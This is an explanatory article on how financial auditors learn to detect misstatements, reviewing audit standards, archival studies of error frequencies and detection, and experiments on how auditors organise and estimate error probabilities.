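# How Auditors Learn to Detect Financial Misstatements

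## What auditors judge, and what they need to know to judge it

In a financial statement audit, an outside accounting firm examines a company's accounts and gives a written opinion on whether they present the company fairly. The company's own staff and managers, known as the preparers, produce the accounts, which consist of the balance sheet, the income statement, the cash flow statement and the notes. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies. Under *AS 1000* (2024), its standard on auditors' general responsibilities, management is responsible for the statements and their preparation, and the auditor for the opinion.

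That division of labour makes auditing a good field for studying how well people can learn to judge work they don't produce. Accounting researchers have studied auditors' judgments since the 1970s, and much of their work bears on whether years of experience make auditors better at finding misstatements. The question has some new interest now that software does part of the work of preparing and checking accounts.

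The PCAOB's *AS 2810* (2010) defines a misstatement as a difference between what the company reported and what the accounting rules require, whether in an amount, a classification or a disclosure. An unintentional misstatement is an error and an intentional one is fraud, and auditors have to look for both. Suppose a clerk at a bicycle wholesaler types an invoice for $1,200 as $12,000. This is an error, but it would be fraud if the sales director, to earn a bonus, had invoices written up for bicycles that nobody ordered. In *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, the chief accountant of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, criticised auditors who begin any discussion of fraud with the limits of their responsibility for it.

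Many misstatements are too small to matter. A misstatement is material if it could change the decision of someone who relies on the accounts. Under the PCAOB's test, which comes from the US Supreme Court, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of information. If the wholesaler earns $2 million a year, an unrecorded repair bill of $900 wouldn't change anyone's decision. But materiality doesn't depend only on size, and the same $900 might be material in a year when omitting it turned a small loss into a small profit.

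Auditors divide their work by transaction cycle and audit objective. A transaction cycle is a group of related accounts and processes. In the wholesaler's sales cycle, a shop orders bicycles, the warehouse ships them, the office sends an invoice and the shop pays. Each step is recorded in sales, receivables (money that customers owe) or cash. An audit objective is the property the auditor is checking. One objective for the stock of bicycles is existence, which the auditor tests by picking entries from the stock list and going to the warehouse to see the bicycles. Another is completeness, which the auditor tests by picking bicycles in the warehouse and looking for them on the list. A test in the wrong direction will miss the misstatement, however carefully the auditor does it.

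### How an engagement runs

An audit begins with risk assessment, in which auditors learn how the business works and consider where its accounts are likely to be wrong. US risk standards (reproduced in Justia, 2010) divide the risk of misstatement into two parts. Inherent risk is how prone an item is to material misstatement before anyone considers the company's controls. Control risk is the chance that those controls will fail to prevent or catch a misstatement in time. Last year's bicycle models carry inherent risk because someone has to estimate what they will sell for. Control risk is high if the clerk who opens the post also records customers' payments.

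These assessments decide how much testing follows. Bonner (1990), in *Experience Effects in Auditing*, describes the audit risk model that auditors use to plan their tests. In its usual textbook form the model is a product:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × analytical procedure risk × test of details risk

Audit risk is the chance of giving the wrong opinion on accounts that are materially misstated. It is the product of inherent risk, control risk, analytical procedure risk and tests of details risk. The last two are the chances that each kind of test will miss a material misstatement that has got past the controls. Suppose a firm accepts an audit risk of 5%, sets inherent risk at 100%, and sets control risk and analytical procedure risk at 50% each. It can then accept a 20% chance that tests of details will miss a misstatement, since 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05. If the controls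 turn out to be worthless, that 20% falls to 10% and the auditors must test more. Auditors usually grade these risks as low, medium or high, so they use the formula more to guide their reasoning than to calculate. It still shows the danger of overrating the controls at the start, which leads auditors to test less and so gives them fewer chances to discover the mistake.

In analytical procedures, auditors compare the recorded figures with what they expect from prior years, ratios or other data. Receivables that grow faster than revenues are a standard warning sign, and they appear in the PCAOB's list of matters that bear on the risk of fraud. Auditors make these comparisons when they plan the audit, often again to test particular figures, and in an overall review at the end. When management explains an unusual figure, the auditor has to find evidence for the explanation. In tests of details,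 the auditor checks individual items, for example by tracing an invoice to a shipping record, counting stock, or writing to a customer to confirm what the customer owes.

The auditors list the misstatements they find, leaving out only the clearly trivial. If they tested a sample, they also use its errors to estimate the misstatement in the items they did not test. They take the list to management, usually as proposed adjustments, and management decides whether to correct the accounts. The auditors then check the corrections and judge whether the remaining misstatements are material. They also consider which corrections management accepts, because accepting only those that raise profit shows bias. If the statements are fair in all material respects, the audit firm issues an unqualified opinion. If a material misstatement remains, the opinion is qualified or adverse. An unqualified opinion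 offers reasonable assurance, which the PCAOB describes as high but not absolute.

### Who does which work

Audit firms are steep hierarchies. Practice varies, but staff auditors, who are in their first two years or so, normally do the tests of details and much of the testing of controls. They record their tests, evidence and conclusions in workpapers. Seniors run the daily work at the client's premises, handle the harder accounts and review the staff's workpapers. Managers plan, assess risk, review the seniors' work and discuss adjustments with the client. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1201* (2010), the partner in charge is responsible for the whole engagement and for supervising the team. *AS 2101* lets the partner get help with planning and review, but the partner remains responsible. Under *AS 1220*, another reviewer then evaluates the team's significant judgments by talking to the team and reading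 its documentation.

The staff auditors in Bonner's study, who had two years' experience, had extensive training and some practice in assessing control risk but little or none in assessing analytical procedure risk. The managers, who had about five to seven years' experience, had done and reviewed both kinds of assessment. In a survey by Abdolmohammadi that Bonner cites, partners and managers at large firms estimated that various internal control tasks require between 1.3 and 2.9 years' experience on average.

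Auditors judge different things at different ranks. A staff auditor looks at the client's invoices, while a partner looks mostly at what other auditors have written about them.

### Whether auditors only judge

The argument that auditors only judge financial statements rests on the independence rules. Under the SEC's Rule 2-01, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), an accountant is not independent of an audit client if the accountant keeps its records, prepares the financial statements it files or originates the data underlying them. The only exception is for services whose results can reasonably be expected not to be subject to audit procedures. SEC staff read that exception narrowly. In the SEC's *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence* (2017), they refuse to extend it to bookkeeping for a subsidiary too small to matter, because deciding whether a subsidiary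 matters is itself part of auditing. They consider even giving a client templates for its financial statements to be taking part in preparing them.

The international ethics code for accountants, as amended by IFAC's *Revisions to the Non-Assurance Services Provisions of the Code*, forbids audit firms to provide bookkeeping to clients that are public interest entities (broadly, listed companies, banks and insurers). It makes a narrow exception for the separate statutory accounts of some related companies. South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, still lists the ban in its *Summary of Prohibitions in the IESBA Code Applicable to Audits of PIEs* (2024). The ban is meant to prevent the "self-review threat", the danger that a firm will end up judging its own entries.

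For other clients, including most small companies, the firm may do "routine or mechanical" bookkeeping. The client must make any judgments the work needs, and the firm must deal with any threat to its independence, for instance by giving the job to people outside the audit team. IFAC's examples include posting transactions that the client has already coded and calculating depreciation once the client has decided how long an asset will last. The firm may even prepare the financial statements it audits, using balances that the client has approved.

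There are other objections to the claim. Auditors study bookkeeping before they audit anything, and the PCAOB counts proficiency in accounting standards as part of an auditor's competence. Proposing an adjustment also involves some preparation, because the auditor has to work out which accounts should change and by how much, although only management can enter the change. Judging an estimate is even closer to preparing one, since an auditor who calls management's allowance for bad debts unreasonable has to produce a figure or range that would be reasonable. The rules also cover a firm's relationship with a client, not the jobs a person may hold over a career. A former bookkeeper can become an auditor, and the SEC rule allows a client's former employee to join the audit firm, but that person must stay out of audits covering the period of the old job.

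And auditors produce a great deal of audit work. Documentation is compulsory, and staff auditors start writing workpapers almost at once.

The rest of the evidence therefore has to be read with two senses of "producing" in mind. Producing accounts means recording transactions, choosing how to treat them and drawing up the statements. Producing audit work means designing tests, carrying them out, and writing down the evidence and the conclusion. An auditor of listed companies judges accounts without producing them for those clients, and may never have produced any outside a classroom. A senior who reviews a staff auditor's workpapers, however, has usually produced hundreds of similar ones. So even if seniors review well, that is not evidence that people can learn to review work they have never done. How well auditors find misstatements in accounts is better evidence on that point, although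 these auditors have still been taught how accounts are made.

### Knowledge, experience and expertise

In *Experience, Expertise and Expert-Performance Research in Public Accounting*, Davis and Solomon (1989) argued that expertise should be defined by how well a person performs rather than how much the person knows, because the reason for studying expertise was to improve audits. They found researchers using both definitions. They also objected that researchers had been measuring auditors' skill by years of experience, meaning time spent in a post or at a task, without checking that this was right.

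Auditors' performance is hard to measure because nobody can look up the correct inherent risk of an account, and auditors seldom learn afterwards whether a judgment was right. Bonner notes that researchers often used the judgments of experienced auditors as the standard. That standard can't show whether experienced auditors judge well. One way to avoid this problem is to use seeded errors, which are misstatements that researchers place in the test material.

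The accounting researcher Robert Libby and his colleagues supplied the model that much of this literature uses. As Bonner and Walker (1994), in *The Effects of Instruction and Experience on the Acquisition of Auditing Knowledge*, summarise it, it has two steps:

knowledge = f(instruction, experience, ability)

performance = g(knowledge, ability)

*Determinants of judgment performance in accounting settings* (Libby and Luft, 1993) adds motivation and environment to the list. In the simple version, experience appears only in the first line, so ten years of auditing improve a judgment only if they taught the auditor something the task requires. Ability appears in both lines, which makes comparisons between ranks hard to interpret. Managers may do better than staff because they have learned more, or because the firm promoted its most able people.

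Bonner tested whether managers outperform staff auditors because of what they know or because they are generally more able. She gave both groups two tasks of similar structure. Both had been trained to assess control risk, but only the managers knew much about analytical procedure risk. The managers' knowledge helped them only with analytical procedure risk, where it improved both their choice of facts to consider and the weight they gave each one. Greater general ability should have helped them on both tasks. If experience helps only when it adds relevant knowledge, that explains why some earlier studies found no benefit from it. Ashton and Brown (1980) had auditors rate payroll controls and found that extra years of experience made no difference. Most of the auditors relied on whether the company separated incompatible duties, which is among the first things that courses and firms teach.

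Two kinds of knowledge matter most for finding misstatements. Error frequency knowledge is knowing how often each kind of misstatement occurs, overall or within a particular cycle, objective or industry. Error pattern knowledge is knowing which accounts and ratios a given misstatement distorts, and in which direction. Suppose the bicycle wholesaler calculates its cost of sales as opening stock plus purchases less closing stock. Suppose also that it either recorded a $600,000 sale in December but shipped the goods in January, or failed to record a $600,000 supplier's invoice for bicycles already in the warehouse.

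| | Correct accounts | Sale recorded too early | Purchase left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $40.0m | $40.6m | $40.0m |
| Cost of sales | $28.0m | $28.0m | $27.4m |
| Gross margin | 30.0% | 31.0% | 31.5% |
| Receivables | $4.0m | $4.6m | $4.0m |
| Receivables in days of sales | 36.5 | 41.4 | 36.5 |
| Owed to suppliers | $3.0m | $3.0m | $2.4m |

Either mistake adds $600,000 to profit and lifts the margin, so an auditor who looks only at the margin cannot tell them apart. One who knows the patterns looks next at receivables and at what the company owes its suppliers. But the patterns cannot distinguish a real sale recorded early from one the director invented. An auditor who knows that timing errors are much more common than invented sales might check for them first, by pulling the shipping records for the first days of January to see whether any bicycles left the warehouse.

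## Records of the errors that audits find

An auditor who looks for timing errors before looking for invented sales is acting on a belief about how often each occurs. To find out what such beliefs should be, researchers have counted the misstatements that auditors list in their workpapers. This work began in the 1970s to aid research on statistical sampling, because researchers testing sampling methods knew little about the errors in real accounts. *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors* (Caster, Massey and Wright, 2000) reviews the two decades of studies that followed. Most of the larger studies used the files of a single big firm.

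### Which accounts were wrong, and why

Hylas and Ashton (1982) collected 281 misstatements that required adjustment from 152 audits by Peat, Marwick, Mitchell & Co. The four accounts most often misstated were inventory, receivables, property and equipment, and payables. Errors were rarer at larger clients. The two most common causes were personnel problems and cut-off or accrual errors, in which the client records something in the wrong period.

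The personnel problems included staff turnover, inexperience, time pressure, carelessness and incompetence. This result surprised Messier (1982) most, in *Discussant's Response to Audit Detection of Financial Statement Errors*. He thought it awkward for auditors because they find it hard to judge the client's staff before testing some of their work. Auditors classed only 4% of the errors as intentional, but Messier warned against relying on that figure because ordinary tests may miss what someone has deliberately hidden.

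Kreutzfeldt and Wallace (1986) extended this work to 260 Arthur Andersen audits and 1,506 misstatements. Auditors found more and larger errors where they rated management's controls as weak, and at companies with low profits or little cash. Houghton and Fogarty (1991) studied the largest sample, 2,272 misstatements from 480 audits by Deloitte, Haskins & Sells. In their data, 64% of the errors came from transactions that the client did not process systematically. Auditors could have predicted another 10% from the client's industry, business risks and earlier errors. By this count, about three-quarters of the misstatements were in areas that auditors could have identified before testing.

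Some of this knowledge doesn't apply across industries. Bell and Knechel (1994) studied 259 misstatements from 28 audits of property and casualty insurers and found that the accounts most likely to be wrong were loss reserves (estimates of claims still to be paid) and reinsurance. Learning to check inventory first would not help an auditor here, because insurers have no inventory.

The direction of errors is more regular. Caster and colleagues cite seven studies in which errors in sales and receivables tended to overstate the balance, and four in which errors in cost of sales and payables tended to understate it. Ham et al., one of the sources for both patterns, used five years of audits at 20 companies. The results for inventory conflict. Three studies found no tendency in either direction, and one found mostly overstatements. At local Chinese companies in Hong Kong, however, payables were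 usually overstated, because the companies paid for purchases in advance and their controls did not account for this.

Errors are also scarce in some accounts. In 1981 Johnson, Leitch and Neter examined 55 audits of receivables and 26 of inventory, and reported that some of their main findings contradicted auditors' expectations. According to *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a survey of the statistical work, 2.4% of the items were wrong in the median set of receivables, compared with 15.4% for inventory. Error rates in the middle half of the receivables sets ranged from 0.4% to 8.9%. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary audits, because the data sets were chosen for having many errors rather than at random.

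The error rate affects how much an auditor can learn on the job. By 2000, according to Caster and colleagues, auditors often tested only 25 to 30 items. A staff auditor who tests 30 receivables will find no errors about half the time if 2.4% of the client's receivables are wrong, and nearly nine times in ten if 0.4% are. Staff auditors may therefore do many tests before they see enough errors in receivables to have any idea what is usual.

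### How auditors first noticed the errors

Several of these researchers also asked which procedure first revealed the error. They were especially interested in three inexpensive ones, which they called attention-directing procedures: asking the client's staff, carrying out analytical procedures, and expecting last year's errors to recur. An auditor who notices something odd through one of these then investigates it with more detailed tests.

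Hylas and Ashton credited the three with at least a third of the errors, as did Kreutzfeldt and Wallace. Wright and Ashton (1989), who studied 368 proposed adjustments from 186 audits by a Big Eight firm, put the share at half. Among the insurers that Bell and Knechel studied, analytical procedures and inquiry alone accounted for over 56% of the errors, and recalculating figures and checking entries against documents for 28%.

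Results like these seemed to support a cheaper audit, with less testing of documents and more thinking about where errors were likely. Messier was encouraged, but he pointed out that Hylas and Ashton had no information about the clients' internal controls. Analytical procedures may have worked well because auditors already knew from experience which controls were weak. He also objected to comparing how many errors different kinds of evidence revealed without knowing how much of each the auditors had examined. If 80% of the documents in an audit come from inside the client, most of the errors found in documents will be in internal ones, regardless of how reliable they are.

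Two decades later, Austen, Eilifsen and Messier (2003) reached a different result in *Auditor Detected Misstatements and the Effect of Information Technology*, which used data on Norwegian audits for 1997. The Big Five and the largest national firm took part. A contact partner at each firm chose audits meant to be representative, excluding banks and insurers. The firms returned 63 questionnaires and reported no misstatements in five, so the results cover the other 58 engagements. The average client had revenues of about $96 million.

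Auditors on these engagements reported 717 misstatements, including 180 entries that the client had asked for. The engagement manager picked the five largest on each audit, or fewer if there weren't five. The person who had found each one, usually the auditor in charge of the fieldwork, then used notes made during the audit to record how it was found and what had caused it. This gave detailed data on 240 misstatements. Clients corrected about two-thirds of them, averaging $280,500 each, and auditors accepted the rest, averaging $136,900 each, without correction. Average materiality was $373,000, so even these largest misstatements were on average too small to be material alone.

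Austen and colleagues set their percentages beside those of Wright and Ashton, whose data came from 1984–85:

| How auditors first noticed the misstatement | Wright and Ashton | Austen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the client's staff | 13.3% | 14.2% |
| Analytical procedures | 15.5% | 7.8% |
| Expectations from the prior year | 21.5% | 6.9% |
| **All attention-directing procedures** | **50.3%** | **28.9%** |
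| Tests of details: analysis and review | 28.7% | 40.8% |
| Tests of details: documents | 9.1% | 11.9% |
| Tests of details: arithmetic | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| **All three tests of details** | **47.5%** | **61.9%** |
| Confirmations | not reported | 5.0% |
| Watching the inventory count | not reported | 3.2% |
| Other | 2.2% | 0.9% |

Talking to the client's staff found as large a share of the errors in Norway as in the earlier audits. The fall from 50% to 29% came entirely from analytical procedures, whose share halved, and prior-year expectations, whose share fell by two-thirds.

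Austen and colleagues think that computers explain the change. By 1997 every client in the sample had an accounting system that was at least partly computerised, and when auditors chose not to rely on the computer controls, their usual reason was that testing the figures directly was more effective or more efficient. Two of the study's own results fit this explanation poorly. Auditors did rely on the controls in at least 80% of the computerised systems for payroll, payables and receivables, and tests of details accounted for about the same share of errors in computerised parts of the business as in the rest.

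Some of the gap may come from how auditors interpreted the categories. "Analysis and review", which rose by 12 points, covers work such as reading reconciliations and the descriptions of transactions. The name is so similar to "analytical procedures" that the researchers added a footnote distinguishing the two. Auditors filling in a questionnaire translated from English could easily have distinguished them differently.

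The choice of firm may matter more than the decade. Austen and colleagues mention that Houghton and Fogarty, who published only two years after Wright and Ashton but used data from a different firm, credited tests of details with as high a share of errors as the Norwegian study did. Audit methods differed between firms, and a firm that does more detailed testing will find a larger share of errors that way. Messier's objection about unknown effort therefore also applies to his own later study. The percentages show how auditors found the errors, but not how many errors an hour of inquiry or document testing would find.

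### Old data and changing causes

The most detailed records are now old. Wright and Ashton's come from 1984–85 and the Norwegian ones from 1997. Bell and three colleagues (1998) used audits from 1988 to study the effect of computers on misstatements. Comparing the three sets of records gives some idea of which kinds of knowledge last.

The causes of misstatements seem to change over time. In the 1988 audits, 40% of misstatements involved data that someone had calculated wrongly by hand, compared with 8% in the Norwegian audits nine years later. The share involving missing controls rose from 24% to 47%, and the share involving excessive workload among the client's accounting staff rose from 11% to 23%. (Auditors could name more than one cause for a misstatement, so the shares for the full list of causes add up to more than 100%.) An auditor who learned in 1988 to look mainly for calculation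 errors, and kept doing so, would have been focusing on a much less common cause by the time of the Norwegian audits.

Computers probably contributed to the difference between the two samples by taking over arithmetic, but the samples also differ in country and firm, and in 1988 manual miscalculation was slightly more common in computerised systems (41%) than in the others (36%). The Norwegian auditors traced only 2% of misstatements in any way to the client's computer system. However, they found controls missing more often in computerised processes than in manual ones (53% against 37%), and Austen and colleagues suggest that companies may have installed systems faster than they designed controls for them.

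In *Field Data on Accounting Error Rates and Audit Sampling*, Durney, Elder and Glover (2014) analyzed 160 sampling applications from a large firm, all from after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened American rules on audits and internal controls. Errors were significantly smaller and less frequent than in earlier research. Samples had also become larger, which gives each auditor more chances to find an error, but the lower error rate works against this.

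The direction of errors in each account is the finding most likely to hold over time. The studies that agree on it span 1979 to 1991 and cover several firms, and the pattern has ordinary business reasons. For example, a company can more easily forget a bill that hasn't arrived than record one that doesn't exist. The Hong Kong exception suggests that auditors should learn the reason along with the pattern. Percentages for causes or procedures are much less worth memorising.

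### Errors that never reach the files

All these studies count the errors that auditors detected. Suppose that in one year, across all the wholesalers that a firm audits, stock clerks make 100 pricing mistakes and bookkeepers leave out 100 suppliers' bills. Auditors catch 90% of the pricing mistakes, because they can recalculate the stock list. They catch only 30% of the missing bills, which leave no entry in the books to test. The firm's files will then show 90 pricing mistakes and 30 missing bills. A trainee who studies the files will conclude that pricing mistakes are three times as common as missing bills, although the two are equally common. The files reflect how easily auditors can detect each kind of error as well as how often it occurs.

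The mistake matters most when auditors decide where to look. The accounts that the firm has just approved still contain 10 pricing mistakes and 70 missing bills, so auditors who rely on the files would focus on the smaller problem. If the firm then moves hours from bills to stock lists, next year's files may show 95 pricing mistakes and 20 missing bills, and the false lesson will look better supported.

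Five studies described by Caster and colleagues found this kind of bias in real audit evidence. Researchers seeded errors into customers' balances, half of them too high and half too low, and sent the customers confirmation requests. Customers were more likely to report balances that were too high, as one might expect of people asked to agree that they owe money. In one of the studies, by Caster, customers reported only 47% of the errors.

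This casts some doubt even on the pattern that looked most secure. If customers complain mainly about overstatements, auditors will find mainly overstatements in receivables, whatever the true mix of errors. Festge, who commented on one of the first error studies in 1979, asked whether auditors had designed their tests specifically to look for overstatements. The pattern in payables may have a similar weakness, because auditors who look for missing liabilities will find more understatements. Neither point shows that the patterns are false, but seven studies that share a biased method support them less strongly than seven independent studies would.

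Auditors' expectations can also distort the counts. If they think a client is low-risk, they may test less, find fewer errors and take that as proof that they were right. Caster and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, but they also cite work by Mock and Wright that suggests the effect may be weaker than it sounds. Mock and Wright found only a loose connection between clients' risks and auditors' test plans, partly because firms used standard audit programmes. Standard programmes are a poor way to respond to risk, but they make error counts from different clients easier to compare.

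Materiality also affects what auditors propose to correct. *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgments* uses the materiality amounts that audit firms reported to the PCAOB during inspections and locates each within the normal range for that kind of client. Auditors who chose a looser amount, near the top of the range, worked fewer hours and proposed smaller adjustments. In extreme cases, looser materiality also went with more restatements. This suggests that the smaller adjustments don't just reflect auditors choosing looser amounts for clients with cleaner accounts, and that at some of these clients auditors missed errors or let them pass.

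In principle, dividing each count by its detection rate corrects it. The 90 pricing mistakes divided by 0.9 and the 30 missing bills divided by 0.3 both give 100. But when Caster and colleagues wrote, researchers had studied few procedures besides confirmations and analytical procedures closely enough to estimate their detection rates. They recommended seeding errors to test the others, such as recalculation and physical observation. They also proposed checking every transaction in an account that auditors had already examined in the usual way, to see what the first audit had missed.

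## Tests of what auditors know about error frequencies

Once researchers had counts of real misstatements, they could test how accurately auditors estimate the frequency of each kind. *Experience and Error Frequency Knowledge as Potential Determinants of Audit Expertise* (Ashton, 1991) compared auditors' estimates with archival error data and related the results to the auditors' experience. Other researchers have cited it among studies in which experienced auditors did no better than inexperienced ones.

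An answer key drawn from audit files has the same flaws as the files. In the invented example of the wholesalers, pricing mistakes and missing bills are equally common, but the firm's files show three times as many pricing mistakes. An auditor who knew the true frequencies would get a poor score, while one who had absorbed the firm's files would get a perfect score. Scores also depend on which clients the records come from. An auditor who has spent ten years on insurers may know insurers' errors well and still score poorly on a test based on manufacturers' records.

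### Learning frequencies from examples

Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing how often people see each error, so that the scoring doesn't depend on what earlier audits caught. In *Frequency Judgments in an Audit-Related Task*, Butt (1988) showed people a series of errors on slides, some more often than others, and then tested how well they could judge how often each had appeared. Experienced auditors judged the relative frequencies of the errors better than novices did, but they were no better at judging the frequencies of words. Their advantage therefore seems to come from knowing about errors rather than from better memory in general.

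People can also learn frequencies from summary statistics. *Audit Category Knowledge as a Precondition to Learning from Experience* (Bonner, Libby and Nelson, 1997) notes, citing Butt's work, that people learn these frequencies less accurately than ones they have experienced, and can use them in fewer kinds of thinking. A trainee who memorises a table of error rates may therefore learn less than one who has met the errors one at a time.

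The usual explanation of how people learn frequencies is that memory keeps a separate trace of each event, and people judge how often something happens by gathering the traces and comparing their numbers. Psychologists at first believed that this learning was automatic and didn't depend on ability, motivation or intention. If so, auditors would learn error frequencies simply by working.

Later experiments made this look too optimistic. As Bonner and colleagues recount, Barsalou and Ross (1986) found that people kept track of how often they saw members of natural categories, such as birds or fruits, but kept track of round things or red things only if the researchers had taught them to think in those categories. Audit categories are even less natural, so a new auditor who finds a January bicycle sale invoiced in December may remember it as a problem with that customer and not add it to a mental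 count of wrong-period errors. Auditors' knowledge of error frequencies therefore depends partly on how they group errors.

### How auditors group errors

Auditors do seem to know of more errors as they gain experience. Tubbs (1992), in *The Effect of Experience on the Auditor's Organization and Amount of Knowledge*, gave 95 people at four levels of experience 15 minutes to list errors that might occur in the sales, receivables and cash receipts of a typical wholesaler or manufacturer. Those with more auditing experience listed more errors, more unusual errors and fewer incorrect items. The task tested how much they could recall, but a person can list many errors without knowing which are common.

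Tubbs also used a prediction task to find out which features of an error people attend to. The department where the error occurred and the control objective it violated stood out. Only the control objective seemed to become more prominent with experience.

In *The Structure of Auditors' Knowledge of Financial Statement Errors*, Frederick, Heiman-Hoffman and Libby (1994) studied grouping directly by having audit managers (median experience five years), staff auditors (median one year) and auditing students sort cards. The students could not sort the errors by transaction cycle or audit objective, and instead grouped errors with similar wording. The staff auditors grouped errors by cycle much as the managers did, but their groups by objective were closer to those in textbooks and auditing standards than the managers' were. The managers had refined their groups, apparently through planning and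 carrying out tests.

*Knowledge Structure and the Estimation of Conditional Probabilities in Audit Planning* (Nelson, Libby and Bonner, 1995) later used two errors chosen with the help of this study. In one, next period's sales "were included" in this year's revenue. In the other, fictitious investments "were included" in the account balance. A student might pair them because of the shared phrase, even though the sales were recorded in the wrong period and the investments were invented. An experienced auditor would be more likely to pair the sales error with treasury bills recorded in the wrong period.

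Grouping errors by objective is useful because it puts together errors with similar causes, and because the same testing technique often works for one objective in every cycle. For example, an auditor can check whether recorded sales or investments are genuine by tracing the entries back to documents.

But researchers disagree about whether auditors move steadily towards this way of grouping. Davis (1997), in *Experience and the organization of auditors' knowledge*, studied auditors at several ranks in the context of early analytical procedures. Inexperienced auditors, managers and partners all organised their knowledge by objective. Experienced staff and seniors, who rank between inexperienced auditors and managers, used a mixture of objective and cycle. Task experience had little effect until auditors had a great deal of it.

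### Two probabilities that are easy to confuse

The way auditors group errors matters because audit plans ask for frequencies within a group. Suppose a firm's records list 100 errors at clients like the bicycle wholesaler. Of these, 40 are in the sales cycle, 30 are wrong-period errors and 18 are both. Two different percentages follow:

P(wrong period | sales) = 18 ÷ 40 = 45%

P(sales | wrong period) = 18 ÷ 30 = 60%

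The vertical bar means "given". An error in sales has a 45% chance of being a wrong-period error, while a wrong-period error has a 60% chance of being in sales.

Suppose a senior has 100 hours for the sales cycle and divides them in proportion to the errors. Wrong-period tests should get 45 hours and all other sales tests 55. A senior who mistakenly uses the 60% figure will give wrong-period tests 60 hours and the others 40. This cuts the time for the other tests by more than a quarter, although they cover 22 of the 40 sales errors.

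The mistake can be much worse in a small cycle. Suppose 5 of the 100 errors are in investments, and 3 of those 5 are wrong-period errors. Wrong-period tests should then get 3/5, or 60%, of the hours spent on investments. The reversed figure is 10%, because 3 of the 30 wrong-period errors are in investments. An auditor who confused the two would neglect the most common kind of error in that cycle. The two percentages agree only when the cycle and the objective have the same total number of errors.

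Audit plans depend on more than error frequency. Bonner and colleagues mention how long each test takes, how well it works and how much legal liability a missed error could bring. The size of likely errors matters as well. But an auditor who gets the frequencies backwards starts planning with a mistaken idea of which errors are more common.

The way auditors organize errors in memory may explain the confusion. An auditor who groups errors mainly by objective remembers wrong-period errors together, subdivided by cycle. To estimate how many wrong-period errors are in sales, the auditor only has to search that one group. To estimate how many sales errors are wrong-period errors, the auditor must search every group and add up the sales errors.

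The psychologists Gavanski and Hui (1992) call the groups that come readily to mind "natural sample spaces". They found that people's estimates reflected experience much less when a question required some other grouping. In related experiments by Sherman, McMullen and Gavanski (1992), people often seemed to answer the reversed question, which was easier. Auditors usually plan cycle by cycle because they assess a client's controls that way, so an auditor who remembers errors by objective faces the harder question when planning.

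### Testing the confusion on auditors

Nelson and colleagues tested this on 47 auditors from one of the Big Six firms during a staff training session. The auditors had an average of 3.26 years' experience. They first sorted nine errors into three groups in whatever way seemed natural. The errors covered every combination of three cycles and three objectives, so they could be sorted equally well by either. Thirty-six of the 47 auditors sorted them in a way that was closer to a grouping by objective than by cycle.

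Next, the auditors watched the nine errors appear on a screen in random order, with 49 showings in all, each lasting ten seconds. The researchers said the errors came from audits of medium-sized manufacturers and asked the auditors to remember them, but did not mention frequencies. Each auditor saw a different random assignment of cycles and objectives to frequencies. The table gives one possible assignment, with the number of showings for each error.

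| | Sales | Inventory and purchases | Investments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong period | Next year's sales included: 1 | Raw materials shown as received after year-end: 2 | Treasury bills recorded in the wrong period: 4 | 7 |
| Validity | Customers billed twice: 2 | More goods recorded than received: 4 | Fictitious investments: 8 | 14 |
| Valuation | Bad debts underestimated: 4 | Obsolete stock not written down: 8 | Securities not marked down: 16 | 28 |
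| **Total** | 7 | 14 | 28 | 49 |

The auditors answered four unrelated questions to clear their short-term memory, then had to imagine that these errors came from their own experience. In half the conditions, they estimated the chance of a cycle given an objective, and in the other half, the chance of an objective given a cycle. Each auditor answered only one form. The researchers chose pairs for which the correct answer was either 4 out of 28 or 4 out of 7.

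| Correct answer | Average estimate, objective given | Average estimate, cycle given |
|---|---|---|
| 14.3% | 40.6% | 48.6% |
| 57.1% | 56.8% | 46.3% |

The auditors who were given an objective could tell the rare combination from the common one, although they greatly overestimated the rare one's frequency. Those who were given a cycle could not tell the two apart, and their individual answers had a standard deviation of about 31 points, roughly what they would have produced by placing the pointer on the scale at random.

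With the frequencies the researchers chose, auditors who always reversed the question would have answered 57% where the correct answer was 14%, and 14% where it was 57%. The average answers fall between that pattern and the correct one, so they don't prove that the auditors reversed the question. Some may have reversed it while others answered it properly, or many may have guessed.

The auditors then planned an audit of a similar company. They divided 100 hours three times, either across the cycles for each objective or across the objectives for each cycle. They could also put hours into an "other" category, so the averages below don't add up to 100. The last column shows how the hours would be divided in strict proportion to the errors.

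| Times the category had appeared | Hours, objective given | Hours, cycle given | Strict proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 25.3 | 33.3 | 14.3 |
| 14 | 31.5 | 27.5 | 28.6 |
| 28 | 37.4 | 31.0 | 57.1 |

Auditors given an objective planned more hours where they had seen more errors. Those given a cycle, as in a normal audit plan, planned slightly more hours for the rarest kind of error than for the most common. Even in the better plans, hours were far from proportional to error frequency. But the auditors had good reason to be cautious, since a real plan can't ignore a risk just because it is uncommon.

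Nelson and colleagues checked several other explanations. When told to sort the errors by cycle or by objective, the auditors did both about equally well, so they understood both groupings. They had also learned the overall frequencies equally well, though not very accurately. They noticed the most common category but hardly distinguished the other two, estimating about 13, 13 and 19 for categories that had appeared 7, 14 and 28 times.

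Knowledge from real audits might also have affected the results. Nelson and colleagues therefore asked another 46 auditors from the same training session to rate how often errors occur in practice. These auditors, who hadn't seen the test errors, thought valuation errors were more common than wrong-period or validity errors, and errors in investments less common than errors in sales or inventory. Their view of investments fits Hylas and Ashton's list of the accounts most often wrong. The researchers repeated the probability test without the participants whose questions had involved valuation or investments, and got the same result.

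The statistical evidence for the difference in probability estimates is modest. Nelson and colleagues report a one-tailed p-value of 0.04, and a two-tailed test, which allows for a difference in either direction, would give about 0.08. The result for audit hours is stronger, with a p-value of 0.03 on a conventional test.

Coyne, Biggs and Rich (2010) raise a more serious doubt in *Priming/Reaction-Time Evidence of the Structure of Auditors' Knowledge of Financial Statement Errors*, which used both card sorting and a priming test. In a priming test, people respond to one item just after seeing another, and a faster response suggests that memory links the two closely. Managers and staff sorted errors mainly by objective, as before, but the response times showed managers organising them mainly by cycle and staff using neither as their main grouping.

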